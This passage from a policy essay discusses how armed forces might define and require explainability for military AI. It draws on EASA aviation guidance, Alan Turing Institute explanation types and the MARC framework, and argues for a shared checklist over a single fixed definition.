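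EASA's requirements for explanation depend on the AI's role. A system that only improves what a pilot can see needs no special explanations beyond existing cockpit design rules, but one that helps the pilot choose a route does need them, because the pilot has to judge its advice. The model that recommends the relay server would resemble the route adviser. EASA also planned at first to exclude machine learning from the most safety-critical functions, because there were not yet accepted ways to show that it met some of the guidance. An armed force could likewise refuse to rely on an AI forecast where the possible harm is greatest and nobody can test the explanation adequately.

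The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Military forces can adopt its methods more easily than they can gather comparable evidence, because airlines record normal flights as well as accidents, while a cyber force may never find out how its operation affected a hospital.

### Explanation or tested reliability

Wood would put more of the effort into predictability. He discusses a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Nobody can know exactly what it will do, because nobody knows what it will find, but the same is true of soldiers sent on the mission. He cares about whether people can predict how the drone will behave in a given situation.

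EASA allows for a similar approach. It accepts that developers may not always be able to open the black box and asks them to address the remaining risk by other means. The Alan Turing Institute distinguishes process-based explanations, which show that an organisation followed good practice in building and using a system, from outcome-based explanations, which clarify a specific result. Test records and approvals are process-based explanations.

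The commander could not tell from a record of success on other networks whether this hospital's backup route runs through the relay server. An explanation can address that route in detail and still be wrong. The candidate definition therefore requires tested explanations, which take more work than testing or explanation alone. For software that acts within seconds, where tested reliability matters most, Meerveld and Lindelauf would shift the emphasis from overseeing every action to designing agents that are predictable, explainable and traceable.

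### The case against a single definition

Wood and colleagues argue that people should stop debating "AI" in general and name the specific system and its use. Military AI ranges from facial recognition to logistics, and a criticism of one system may not apply to another. Their argument is about the term "AI", but it extends to "explainable". If one supplier has to provide a list of rules to meet that term, another a tested forecast and a third a search log, a force could drop the term and write those requirements directly into each contract.

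Other work on military and safety-critical systems supports this. *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* (2025), the peer-reviewed account of MARC, rejects a one-size-fits-all standard for responsible use. Assaad and Hepworth (2025) also want context-specific approaches to responsible military AI. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) finds no easily reusable, detailed definition of an explainable autonomous system, and recommends working out each system's requirements with representatives of everyone it concerns.

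Once a definition exists, suppliers will design products to satisfy it, and officials may treat it as a box to tick, as Wood warned. A definition written in 2026 may also be a poor fit for agents by 2028. Separate requirements are easier to revise, and they stop suppliers from using the word "explainable" to hide a missing data source.

These arguments are strong against one fixed standard for all systems, but less convincing against a shared list of things to consider. Without such a list, an office that starts from scratch on every contract can easily forget the record for investigators, or leave it out because it is expensive. Staff who move between systems would have to learn each time what an explanation should contain. Even MARC keeps the same principles across its 75 contexts and changes how people apply them.

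Allies have another reason to use the same list. One might require 90% fidelity and another 99%, and they might disagree about whether deleting hospital records counts as an attack. If both recorded the same elements and the minimum they had applied, each could still use the other's file on the relay server to see which checks it had to repeat.
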